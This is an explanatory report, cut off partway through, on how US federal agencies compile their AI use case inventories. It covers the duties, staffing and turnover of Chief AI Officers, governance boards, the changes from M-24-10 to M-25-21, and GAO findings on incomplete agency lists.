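# Chief AI Officers and AI governance boards in compiling the US Federal AI Use Case Inventory

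## What did M-24-10 ask of Chief AI Officers and governance boards?

An AI use case inventory is a US federal agency's yearly list of the ways it uses artificial intelligence (AI). Each agency sends its list to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, and publishes as much of it as the law allows. OMB then combines the public lists into one dataset, called the consolidated inventory. In March 2024, OMB's memorandum M-24-10 made a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) in each agency responsible for the list and required the largest agencies to set up a board of senior officials to oversee their use of AI. In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which kept the officers and boards but changed some of their duties.

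### Where the inventory comes from

President Trump started the inventory in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, passed as part of a defense authorization law. Section 7225 of the act requires agencies to take an inventory every year under instructions from OMB. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required every agency to name a CAIO and left OMB to define the job. OMB published a draft of M-24-10 on 1 November 2023, took public comments, and issued the final text, signed by its director, Shalanda Young, on 28 March 2024.

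*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) extended the inventory to independent regulatory agencies, which both executive orders had left out. From the 2024 inventory onward, the memorandum also required agencies to mark which uses could affect people's rights or safety and to report how they were managing the risks.

The statute became important in January 2025, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, because an inventory that rested on that order alone would have lost its legal basis. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) cited the Act, Executive Order 13960 and OMB's own new memorandum as authority for the next round.

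### What counts as a use, and who is exempt

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, deliver services, improve decisions or benefit the public. Because agencies list scenarios rather than software, an image-recognition product that two bureaus use for different purposes would presumably make two entries. The definition covers AI inside other software, AI that a contractor built for the agency, and uses that exist only as approved plans. If an agency was unsure whether a use qualified, it had to include it.

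The inventory excludes AI that is part of a national security system, anything within the intelligence community, and most research and development. But agencies do include research if the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving it into operations.

The Defense Department did not have to list its AI uses individually, but M-24-10 required it to report each year how many fell within the memorandum's scope, how many of them affected rights or safety, and how far those complied with the required safeguards. Other agencies had to report the same totals for any use that law or government-wide policy kept them from disclosing. In principle, the public could learn how many undisclosed uses there were without learning what they were for.

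### The officer

The head of each agency remained answerable for the agency's use of AI, and the CAIO took "primary responsibility" on the head's behalf. M-24-10 listed 21 duties for the CAIO: ten on coordinating the agency's use of AI, four on promoting innovation and seven on managing risk.

As part of their coordinating duties, CAIOs had to maintain "awareness of agency AI activities", partly by creating and maintaining the annual inventory. On this wording, the inventory is a by-product of the larger duty to know what the agency is doing with AI, so a CAIO who filed a tidy inventory without knowing what AI the field offices were using would have failed at the main task.

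The CAIO's other duties affected the inventory less directly. The CAIO was the agency head's senior adviser on AI and had a place in the agency's senior decision-making forums. The CAIO also wrote the agency's compliance plan, a public account of how it would follow the memorandum, due within 180 days and then every two years until 2036. The CAIO advised the chief financial officer on what the work would cost and the chief human capital officer on the skills it would need. The CAIO also ran a program to identify and manage risks, oversaw compliance, and worked with other officials on controls to keep noncompliant AI out of use. One such control was the Authorization to Operate, the formal approval that a federal information system needs before it runs.

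The CAIO could not delegate two decisions. One was to determine that a use on OMB's list of presumptively risky purposes was not in fact risky. The other was to waive one or more safeguards for a particular use.

The CAIO did almost everything else "in coordination with" other officials, who kept all their existing powers. This is probably the weakest point in the design. M-24-10 required that CAIOs have "the necessary authority" for their responsibilities, but it did not define that authority or expressly give them the power to make a bureau disclose its AI. An agency head could grant that power. Otherwise, the CAIO had to rely on persuasion and whatever leverage the approval process offered.

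To help with this, OMB set minimum ranks for CAIOs. In the 24 largest departments and agencies, called CFO Act agencies because the Chief Financial Officers Act names them, the CAIO had to hold a post in the Senior Executive Service or at an equivalent level. In other agencies, the CAIO had to be at least a GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule, the main civil service pay scale. OMB asked that CAIOs be senior enough to deal regularly with the agency's leadership, including the deputy secretary, but did not set a single reporting line.

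Under M-24-10, agencies had 60 days, until 27 May 2024, to designate a Chief AI Officer (CAIO). Those that already had a CAIO had to consider whether that person needed more authority or should be replaced. After that, agencies had to tell OMB of any change or vacancy within 30 days.

Agencies could give the CAIO role to an existing official, such as the chief information officer or the chief data officer, provided that the person had significant expertise in AI. At CFO Act agencies, a primary role of the CAIO also had to be AI specifically, rather than data or information technology in general. This condition is hard to reconcile with appointing a chief information officer, who already has a large job in information technology. M-24-10 gave no test, such as a share of working time, for deciding when AI had become a primary role as well.

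### The board

Only CFO Act agencies had to convene an AI governance board, and they had 60 days to do so. The deputy secretary or equivalent chaired the board, and the CAIO was vice-chair. Young added that agencies should not assign either role to anyone else. The full board, including the deputy secretary, had to meet at least twice a year. An agency could use an existing body, such as its data governance board, if that body met these conditions.

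The membership was broad. Young required senior officials responsible for at least 15 areas:

- information technology, cybersecurity, data, statistics and privacy;
- civil rights and civil liberties, equity, and legal advice;
- budget, procurement, human capital and agency management;
- customer experience, program evaluation, and the program offices that put AI to use.

Agencies were also to consider a seat for the inspector general's office, and Young encouraged boards to consult outside experts.

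M-24-10 says much less about the board's powers than about its membership. The board was to govern the agency's use of AI, "including to remove barriers" to that use and to manage the risks. M-24-10 did not require boards to compile the inventory, check it for gaps or approve it before release. It also gave them no vote on determinations or waivers, which were left to the CAIO. The board, the CAIO or another suitable office could serve as the independent reviewer of a risky system. Each CFO Act agency's AI strategy had to cover both governance through the CAIO and the board and improvements to the inventory, which is about as closely as the memorandum connects the board to the inventory. An agency could choose to have its board review the inventory, but two meetings a year would leave little time to go through a long list.

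The board did give the CAIO access to the deputy secretary, who could give orders to the bureaus, and to people from the program offices, who knew which AI systems they were running.

CAIOs from different agencies also meet in the Chief AI Officers Council. Under M-24-10, the Council's work was to promote shared templates, pass on lessons and technical resources, and point out uses worth copying. OMB also made it the main channel for agencies to share use cases with one another. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, chaired it in 2024, according to FedScoop, a government technology news outlet. The Council's *Leadership & Members* page now lists her successor, Gregory Barbaccia, as its head. The Council has no role in approving agency inventories.

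### One use, from program office to public list

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on federal AI policy mentions software that helps Department of Veterans Affairs clinicians find lung nodules during cancer screening. Suppose a clinical office in the department had decided to adopt such a tool in mid-2024. Under M-24-10 and that year's instructions, the tool would have reached the public list as follows.

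1. The clinical office sets money aside or gets a purchase plan approved. From then on the tool counts as a planned use and belongs in the inventory, though no patient has yet been scanned with it.
2. The CAIO has to find out about it. OMB put the duty to keep the inventory on the CAIO and the duty to report on "each agency", but it did not name anyone in a program office who had to come forward. Each agency had to work out its own way of asking.
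3. The agency writes the entry, stating what the tool is for, what it produces and what stage it has reached. The clinical office is likely to be the only one that knows the answers.
4. The agency classifies the use. Medical diagnosis was on OMB's list of presumptively risky purposes, so the entry had to carry that label unless the CAIO made a documented determination to the contrary and reported it to OMB within 30 days.
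5. The agency sends the entry to OMB on an electronic form, for 2024 by 16 December.
6. The agency decides what to hold back from the public. It could withhold only what law or policy protected, and only those details where the rest was fit to publish. Embarrassment was not a valid reason. It then posts the remaining entries on its website as a machine-readable file.
7. OMB adds the published entry to the consolidated inventory.

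The public entry for a risky use had to describe the system in plain language, to serve as notice to the people the system affected. An omission at the second step would therefore have deprived patients of that notice and made it easier to use the tool without the safeguards.

The board is not required to take part in any of the seven steps. OMB checks the inventory late in the process and can query only what an agency has sent. Whether the inventory is complete depends mostly on the second step, which had the least detailed rules.

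### What M-25-21 kept and changed

Russell Vought, OMB's director under Trump, rescinded M-24-10 on 3 April 2025 but kept its main structure in the replacement memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Every agency still needs a CAIO, who may still be an existing official with significant AI expertise. CFO Act agencies still need a board chaired at deputy secretary level, with the CAIO as vice-chair. The Council continues, though it will lapse in April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the new memorandum closely followed the old one, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity more striking than the change.

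That is fair as a description of the structure. The differences are in the detail of the two roles.

| Matter | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rank for a CAIO outside CFO Act agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| CAIO's duty on the inventory | Create and maintain it, as part of staying aware of the agency's AI | Maintain it |
| Compliance plan | CAIO develops it | Agency head's responsibility |
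| Deciding that a presumptively risky use is not risky | CAIO, who cannot delegate | An appropriate official, who notifies the CAIO in writing |
| Waiving a safeguard | CAIO, who cannot delegate | CAIO, who cannot delegate |
| Meetings of the full board | At least two a year | No minimum |
| Areas that must always have a seat on the board | 15 | 8, with 6 more when relevant |
| Yearly totals for uses not listed individually | Required | Not required |

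The change from "create and maintain" to "maintain" may simply reflect that the lists now existed. The loss of the wider duty to stay aware of the agency's AI is more significant, because that duty was the reason for a CAIO to look for unreported uses. The end of the yearly totals matters more for the public, which loses its only regular measure of the AI that agencies do not list. OMB kept part of this reporting in the 2025 instructions. When a CAIO waives a safeguard for a use that the agency withholds, the agency must still publish the number of such uses and the number of requirements waived.

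The areas required on the boards no longer included equity. Procurement, human capital and the program offices moved to the group that attends when relevant. A board that meets without the program offices and has no set number of meetings is less likely to hear about a use missing from the inventory.

The White House described a larger change in the officers' role than the two memos show. It said CAIOs would now "serve as change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy." Under M-24-10, CAIOs were already supposed to advocate for AI within their agencies and to the public. Under M-25-21, they still oversee compliance, track risky uses centrally and decide on waivers, and they now also certify pilot projects that may go ahead without the full safeguards.

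The first decision about risk did move. Vought told agencies to let trained officials assess and accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably those accountable for the program's results. The CAIO can still overrule a determination and declare a use risky, but now does so after the official has decided, relying on a notice from that official, who may well want the system to go ahead.

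In the latest change, an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order borrows an existing statutory definition of AI and leaves the legal definitions unchanged for now, so the inventory covers the same systems as before.

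## Who was appointed, and with what authority, money and staff?

All 24 CFO Act agencies had a CAIO by the May 2024 deadline, an OMB spokesperson told Axios. OMB then published a roster that also named officers at 31 smaller agencies. MeriTalk reported that four of the 24 officers were serving in an acting capacity, at Health and Human Services, Transportation, the Office of Personnel Management and the Agency for International Development. Few agencies created a new job, and most gave the title to an official who already had another leadership role.

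### The first officers

The chief AI officers came from different posts. Eric Hysen had been chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security since the start of the Biden administration and took on the AI role in September 2023. He told Axios that AI-related work took up more than half his time. Christopher Alvares, at Agriculture, was also the department's chief data officer and had begun his career at biotechnology companies, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a roster the trade outlet last updated on 19 October 2026. At Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the job went to Vinay Singh, the chief financial officer. *From Policy to Practice* (Petrosyan and Akinwumi, 2024), a study for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, credits HUD's officer with a business degree and more than 25 years of work experience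 but lists no years of experience in technology or AI.

Two officers were closer to being specialists. Jonathan Mayer, at Justice, had been a professor of computer science and public affairs and had a law degree and a doctorate in computer science. Lisa Einstein became the first CAIO of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, in August 2024. She had been the agency's senior adviser on AI since 2023, so AI was probably her main job, though she also ran an advisory committee.

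*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the appointments. The researchers worked with Stanford University and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies operate. They listed 266 agencies and bureaus and searched public sources for each one's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) until 20 October 2024, using agency websites, AI.gov, search engines and compliance plans. They also interviewed CAIOs under a promise of anonymity and cite six of them.

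They found a named CAIO at 80 of the 266 agencies, or 30%. This figure understates compliance because the list counts bureaus inside departments separately, and M-24-10 was somewhat unclear about whether a bureau needed its own officer. Agencies also had to give the officer's name only to OMB, not publish it. Among agencies that are not part of a larger one, 76% had publicly named a CAIO.

Of the 80 officers, 71 (89%) were dual-hatted, meaning they held the CAIO role alongside another principal job. At least 23 were chief information officers, 12 were chief data officers and five were chief technology officers. Some held three titles at once. Mayer was the only one who came to the post directly from outside government.

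### How much did they know about AI?

M-24-10 called for "significant expertise in AI" but did not define it. Wang and colleagues found that 45 of the 80 had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of those appeared to have worked on AI. Three had doctorates in computer science. One CAIO told them that the CAIO Council itself had too little knowledge of AI. Three others said that people in government poorly understood how AI differs from ordinary software.

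Petrosyan and Akinwumi tried to supply the missing standard. They wrote a benchmark job description, drawing on M-24-10, 14 private-sector job descriptions for heads of AI and similar posts, listings for senior government jobs, a survey with 38 responses and seven follow-up interviews. It has five criteria:

- applied knowledge of AI, including how people design, build and deploy it;
- interdisciplinary expertise across technology, policy and ethics;
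- leadership experience inside and outside the organization;
- "agency acumen", or knowing how the agency works and how to win support within it;
- a focus on advancing the agency's mission.

The 14 private-sector job descriptions called for an average of nine years of direct experience, and 13 of them called for a background in computational sciences.

Petrosyan and Akinwumi then compared the benchmark with the public profiles of eight CAIOs, chosen because their agencies affect housing. The officers did well on leadership, public service, modernizing technology and handling data. Most profiles showed little applied AI experience, and the profiles overall contained little evidence of work on civil rights or the legal evaluation of AI systems. Several officers were also new to their agencies.

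These findings are suggestive at best. A short official biography may leave out relevant work, and no agency supplied a job description when the researchers asked for one. Consumer rights groups provided 61% of the survey responses, so the benchmark leans toward what those groups want from a CAIO. The interviewees also disagreed. One thought a lawyer could not do the job because industry would get too far ahead of the government, while Thomas Meier, chief information officer for the Massachusetts state auditor, cared more about executive experience than the degree. Wang and colleagues reached a similar view of the officers' AI experience, but they too relied mostly on public profiles, so their study only weakly confirms the first.

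For compiling the inventory, knowing the agency may matter more than technical depth. A CAIO has to find out which AI systems dozens of offices are using, which is easier for someone who already knows those offices. Technical knowledge matters more when the CAIO has to judge whether a system is risky or whether a safeguard can be waived.

### The case for and against a second job

Several CAIOs told Wang and colleagues that the deadline was tight and that agencies had no immediate budget or headcount for a new executive. One added that organizations may resist another top-level position and question whether they need it. An insider could start at once and already had working relationships.

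A CAIO who holds a second post may have powers that M-24-10 did not provide. A chief information officer normally has a say in which systems an agency buys and runs, so if the CAIO is also the CIO, a bureau with an unreported AI tool may have to deal with them anyway. Mayer worked in Justice's Office of Legal Policy and would presumably have had to learn about such systems from others.

Small agencies may not have enough AI work for a full-time CAIO. Mark Gray, who was chief information officer, chief data officer and CAIO of the Federal Trade Commission, joked about "small agencies, small budgets and wearing multiple hats". He also said that combining the roles made sense because the duties overlapped.

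Combining the CAIO role with another post leaves less time for each. CAIOs at larger agencies acknowledged to Wang and colleagues that a dedicated post would have benefits, and one described the strain of answering Congress, oversight bodies and the press on top of other duties. By Hysen's estimate, AI took more than half his time, which left less than half for all the other information technology of a very large department.

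M-24-10 also gave every CAIO the conflicting tasks of promoting AI and policing it, whether or not the officer held another job. The National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory panel that had recommended the role, wanted one officer to do both so that the same person would balance innovation against safeguards. A second job can make the conflict worse, because a chief information officer who championed a system may later have to decide, as CAIO, whether to excuse it from a safeguard. Jake Akervik, a HUD technology official whom Petrosyan and Akinwumi interviewed, wanted agencies to empower CAIOs to say "no" when a tool's risks or unknowns outweighed its benefits.

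Giving the Chief AI Officer role to someone who already holds another post probably helps an agency find its AI but makes that AI harder to police. This is an inference from incentives. Wang and colleagues looked at whether agencies had filled the role, and did not test whether full-time officers produced better results than those with a second post.

### Money and staff

Wang and colleagues also searched agencies' budget requests to Congress for fiscal year 2025. They found that 94 of the 266 agencies mentioned AI activities, and counted the other 65% as requesting no specific AI funding. They could find budget documents for only 240 agencies, so the 65% is rough and presumably includes the 26 whose requests they never saw. Of the 94 agencies that mentioned AI, 34 did not give it a separate sum, so only 60 had an explicit budget line.

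Agencies requested small sums to run their CAIOs' offices, averaging $270,000 outside the Defense Department. Transportation asked for about twice that (the paper gives both $552,000 and $522,000), partly to pay for four positions in a new office. At that rate, the average request would cover about two people. Twenty agencies asked for staff to support the CAIO, and all except Defense wanted between one and nine full-time positions each.

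The Defense Department requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, including $49 million for staff. The office had existed since June 2022 and ran its own programs, so its budget is a poor guide to what a Chief AI Officer at another agency would need.

Timing explains some of the low figures. Transportation's request is dated 8 March 2024, almost three weeks before OMB issued M-24-10. Agencies knew from the October 2023 executive order and the draft memorandum that the role was coming, but they did not yet have the final list of duties. An officer who also held another post could borrow staff and money from an existing office, which would not appear in a search for AI funding. Still, the complaints continued after the memorandum came out. In its September 2024 compliance plan, Commerce called AI governance "broadly unfunded", and Agriculture wrote that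 it did not have enough AI talent.

M-25-21 did not settle the matter. In it OMB told agencies to allocate "appropriate resources", which leaves the amount to them.

The supply of AI specialists appears to have shrunk. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal job listings mentioning AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8% of all technical listings. From the start of 2025 until the report came out in April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. The drop is large, although listings don't measure actual hires, and agencies can also bring people in through fixed-term programs such as the US Tech Force, which recruits from industry and elsewhere for two years.

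The workforce cuts of early 2025 probably made the staffing shortage worse. In its hiring drive, the Biden administration expected to bring in about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned for 500 more by September 2025. Many of the recruits were still on probation when the cuts began, and agencies can dismiss probationary staff more easily. Brookings could not establish how many of the recruits left.

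By October 2026, at least one official had said publicly that there were too few staff. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop for AI tasks was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore", as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026). An adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended human review at the same event. Rojas was talking about supervising AI tools, not about the CAIO's office, but an agency with too few staff to review what its AI does may also struggle to document it.

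### Who was left by late 2026

The comparison below uses GovCIO Media's October 2026 roster, which covers 21 of the 24 CFO Act agencies, and the roster OMB published in 2024.

| CAIO or equivalent in October 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Same person as in 2024 | Agriculture, Commerce, General Services Administration, Labor |
| New person, not described as acting | Defense, Education, Environmental Protection Agency, Interior, Treasury |
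| Acting officer | Health and Human Services, NASA, National Science Foundation, Office of Personnel Management, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs |
| "Unknown" | Energy, Homeland Security, HUD, Justice, Social Security Administration |

Only four of the 21 agencies clearly had the same officer after about two and a half years. GovCIO Media used "Unknown" when it could not identify an officer, so the post may still have been filled. Energy, for example, had a deputy CAIO, Helena Fu, who had been the CAIO on the 2024 roster. Some of the named entries are also uncertain. Interior's compliance plan lists Jay McMaster as CAIO, but his LinkedIn profile gives a different title from February 2026.

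The change of president in January 2025 explains part of the turnover, but more officers left later. Antoine McCord became CAIO at Homeland Security in March 2025 and left in August 2026. The acting officer at the National Science Foundation left in January 2026 after nine months. The Food and Drug Administration's first CAIO started in early 2025 and had left by June 2026. Einstein resigned in February 2025, and CISA's entry is also "Unknown".

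Homeland Security and HUD illustrate a drawback of dual-hatting that the 2024 interviews did not bring out. At each department, one person was both chief information officer and CAIO, and their departure left two posts to fill. GovCIO Media could name each department's new chief information officer, one of them acting, but could not tell whether that person had also become CAIO. When both jobs fall vacant together, the older and better-established one seems to be filled, or at least announced, first.

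Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer and head of the CAIO Council, was due to leave at the end of August 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*).

Titles were changing at the same time. The officers at Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission are now "chief SI officers", following Trump's September 2026 order on terminology. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Existing programs continue under the new name.

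### What is known about the boards

There is much less evidence about the governance boards. Wang and colleagues found that 37 of the 42 agency compliance plans published by 20 October 2024 mentioned a governance body. Thirteen of those 37 agencies were outside the CFO Act group and had set one up voluntarily, some by giving the work to an existing committee. In the main text, Wang and colleagues count all 24 CFO Act agencies among the 37, but a note lists Labor and NASA among the five agencies that did not clearly identify a body, so the correct count for CFO Act agencies may be 22.

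Thirty-three of the plans detailed the governance body's structure and the offices involved, and 32 described what it should achieve, but only 14 explained how it would do so. Based on the interviews, Wang and colleagues worried about "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules on paper and leadership suffers.

Little is public about how often the boards met or what they decided. Neither memorandum requires a board to publish minutes. M-24-10 required boards to meet at least twice a year, though MeriTalk reported in 2024 that they would have to meet at least quarterly.

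The Small Business Administration, a CFO Act agency, shows why a mention in a plan is weak evidence that an agency has a governance board. Wang and colleagues counted its plan among those that referred to a governance body. But *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general concluded in September 2026 that it needed a board, more than two years after the deadline for convening one.

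Boards that do function may review fewer individual AI uses in future. The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance plan for OMB memorandum M-25-21* describes a framework, still in development, that ties the level of approval to the risk and, in line with M-25-21, lets lower levels of the organization approve more uses. Senior officials under such a system would rely more on the inventory to know what AI their agency was running, because fewer uses would have come to them for approval.

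## How did agencies find their AI uses, and how complete is the list?

Agencies were compiling inventories before M-24-10 required them to have Chief AI Officers, but the early lists were unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the fiscal year 2022 lists of 23 civilian CFO Act agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 of them had submitted a total of 1,241 uses to OMB, but only five had given complete information about every use.

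Those five had short lists, with 19 uses in all: six at the National Science Foundation, five at the Social Security Administration, four at Justice, three at the Office of Personnel Management and one at Education. The other 15 agencies, which included every one with a long list, had made errors of several kinds:

- Thirteen had left out required details, such as the office responsible or the stage a use had reached.
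- Nine had described the stage in terms that were not on the form. Veterans Affairs, for example, had written "FDA approved".
- Nine had included research and development, 277 uses in total, which the rules excluded.
- Two had listed software that they later decided was not AI. State alone removed 15 such entries.
- Four had duplicate entries.

Agencies attributed the errors to staff mistakes and different interpretations of the instructions. Veterans Affairs said that none of the stages listed on the form fitted its systems and that the form had no "other" option.

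GAO checked whether agencies had followed the instructions for the uses they listed. It did not search for AI they had left off, so a finding of "complete information" does not mean that an agency listed all its uses. The Justice Department passed GAO's check with four listed uses, and its 2024 list had 240.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including 15 to correct an agency's inventory. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO's September review of federal AI requirements, reported that agencies had carried out only four of the 35 by July 2025. Judging by GAO's status notes on individual recommendations, those four concerned a policy roadmap, staff rotation programs and a plan to follow OMB guidance, so none seems to have been an inventory correction. By then agencies had published newer lists under different rules, so the number of recommendations carried out is a poor guide to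 the quality of the current lists.

### How an agency compiles its list

OMB's August 2024 instructions required 12 basic fields for every entry, including the use's name, bureau, purpose, outputs and stage. Uses further along in development could need up to 22 more, covering subjects such as contracts, training data and personal information. Risky uses had a further set on safeguards. For 2025, OMB cut the general fields from 34 to 23, dropping questions such as how long teams had waited for developer tools. An agency that uses no AI must post a notice to that effect.

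Each agency decides how to collect the answers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a GAO audit published in March, describes the process at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), part of Treasury, in unusual detail. When managers approve resources for an AI project, the business leader responsible for it must submit an entry to the agency's internal inventory. Before the system goes into operation, that leader adds documents on the model and its data. A governance team, which the IRS created in 2024 under its Chief Data and Analytics Officer, also asks the whole agency for new and updated entries, as it did in October 2024 and August 2025. The team has a checklist for reviewing entries, including for sensitive details that the public version must omit. Treasury then publishes the releasable entries as part of its own inventory. In December 2024, it published 49 of the 107 entries on the IRS's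 internal list.

The Department of Agriculture relies on a yearly data call, in which the people responsible for AI uses report them. The latest was dated 2 September 2025, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026).

The CAIO's staff play a larger part at Health and Human Services. *Three Quick Points about the 2024 HHS AI Use Case Inventory*, a post by the department's technology policy office (ASTP), credits the Office of the Chief AI Officer with producing the list, helped by colleagues across the department. The post does not mention the governance board, which is consistent with M-24-10, since that memo gave boards no part in compiling inventories.

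Agencies originally had to submit their 2025 inventories to OMB by 4 November and publish them by 2 December, but both deadlines fell during or soon after a 43-day government shutdown, FedScoop reported. OMB moved the deadlines to 22 December 2025 and 28 January 2026.

### The totals

The consolidated inventory has grown quickly since 2023. The 2023 list had 710 uses, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024). OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had 1,757 on 17 December 2024, the day after agencies' submissions were due, and 2,133 by 23 January 2025. The 2025 list has 3,611, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

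| Inventory | Uses | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 (GAO's review) | 1,241, of which 888 public | 20 |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 |
| 2024, first release | 1,757 | 37 |
| 2024, updated January 2025 | 2,133 | 41 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 56 submitting, 41 with individual uses |

The two totals for 2024 differ only because four agencies filed late. Justice added 240 uses, Transportation 66, Education 54 and the National Credit Union Administration 16. The delay mattered for oversight because Justice had labeled 124 of its entries as affecting rights or safety.

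Government Executive calculated that the inventory grew 105% in 2025, using the first 2024 release as the baseline. Brookings got 69% using the updated 2024 list. The lower figure is better because the higher one counts as 2025 growth the 2024 entries of four agencies that filed late.

The counts of agencies for 2025 also differ. Government Executive gives 56 "submitting agencies", while Brookings found 41 that documented individual uses. This is probably because some agencies had only common commercial tools to report, which OMB let them list separately that year. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (USITC, 2026) lists only such tools. By Brookings' count, the number of agencies with individual uses was the same in 2025 as in 2024. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) compares the 56 with the 41 agencies of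 2024, which makes it look as if 15 more had joined.

Not every AI system on the list is in use. Of the 271 uses that Health and Human Services listed for 2024, 104 were in operation and 16 had been retired. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the government's uses with a known stage were still pilots or in earlier development. Martorana (2025), writing in *AI in Action* as federal chief information officer, said that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use in the last year", but this increase was in the number of uses they reported.

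### NASA and the research exemption

NASA listed 18 AI uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren said that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. She said NASA had started to include research uses because of changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 list.

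Earlier figures support her account. NASA had reported 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, close to its 2025 total. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a July report on generative AI, states that NASA and Energy officials attributed the drop in their 2024 totals to a clarified definition of research and development.

| Agency | Fiscal year 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 390 | 18 | 425 |
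| Energy | 117 | 79 | 340 |
| Health and Human Services | 87 | 271 | 447 |
| Veterans Affairs | 40 | 229 | 367 |
| Justice | 4 | 240 | 314 |

(The figures for fiscal year 2022 include uses that agencies withheld from the public.)

The 2024 instructions exempted most research from reporting. For 2025, OMB kept the two existing exceptions to that exemption and added a third, for research meant to develop a particular AI application for the agency's own use. An experimental model that helps a planetary rover choose rocks to study could therefore have been exempt in 2024 and reportable in 2025 without having changed.

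NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide rise in 2025. Without NASA, the list would have grown by about 51%, and without Energy as well, by about 40%. Energy's increase may include new AI, but its total has also changed in the past when the rules on research changed.

### What the list leaves out

The 2025 instructions let agencies report 20 common purposes collectively, including drafting documents, summarizing reports, writing code and sorting email. An agency certifies that it uses AI for such a purpose and has to describe individual uses only if they are high-impact. OMB reasoned that reporting each use had become impractical as AI spread through ordinary office software.

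This saves work but makes the total less informative. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of CFO Act agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop. A deployment on that scale may add nothing to the total of 3,611. Some agencies publish the size of their deployments. The Trade Commission gives the number of licenses or users in bands, such as 1 to 100, and the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* links to a separate spreadsheet with estimated license counts. Agencies differ on which uses they list individually, though, since Government Executive found Microsoft's Copilot in 102 of the individual entries.

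Researchers also have trouble following a use from one year to the next. OMB requires an identifier for each entry but lets agencies remove it from the public version, and Brookings found that the consolidated lists for 2023 and 2024 left identifiers out. Brookings matched uses by agency and name instead, and could link only a little over 1,000 between 2024 and 2025, about half of the 2024 list. For the rest, an outsider often cannot tell whether an agency renamed a use, retired it or stopped reporting it.

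Brookings also notes that the inventories do not cover AI that agencies deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative the Trump administration launched in early 2025. The number of such uses is unknown.

Small agencies report few AI uses. Brookings counted an average of 211 uses in 2025 at agencies with more than 15,000 employees, 48 at midsize agencies and five at those with fewer than 1,000 employees. The difference partly reflects the agencies' missions and their budgets for experiments. It may also reflect how many people each agency can spare to look for AI and fill in the forms. The inventories alone don't show how much each cause matters.

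A short or empty list does not prove that an agency uses little or no AI. The Small Business Administration (SBA) told GAO that it had no uses for fiscal year 2022, but it had deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loan programs in 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. In 2024 it had an internal list of 21 uses but published none of them. Its officials later said that by March 2025 all 21 had been shut down, paused or never deployed. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reported that SBA published its first inventory, with seven uses, in March 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on AI in small business contracting, recommended that SBA adopt policies to ensure it reports every year. SBA had named a CAIO by the May 2024 deadline, so having one was not enough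 to produce an inventory.

### What auditors found inside two agencies

GAO's audit of the IRS is the closest thing to an independent search for missing AI. GAO read documents, interviewed officials and found tools that the internal inventory had omitted. These included the AI that the contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, such as biometric identification, and tools that help criminal investigators gather information online.

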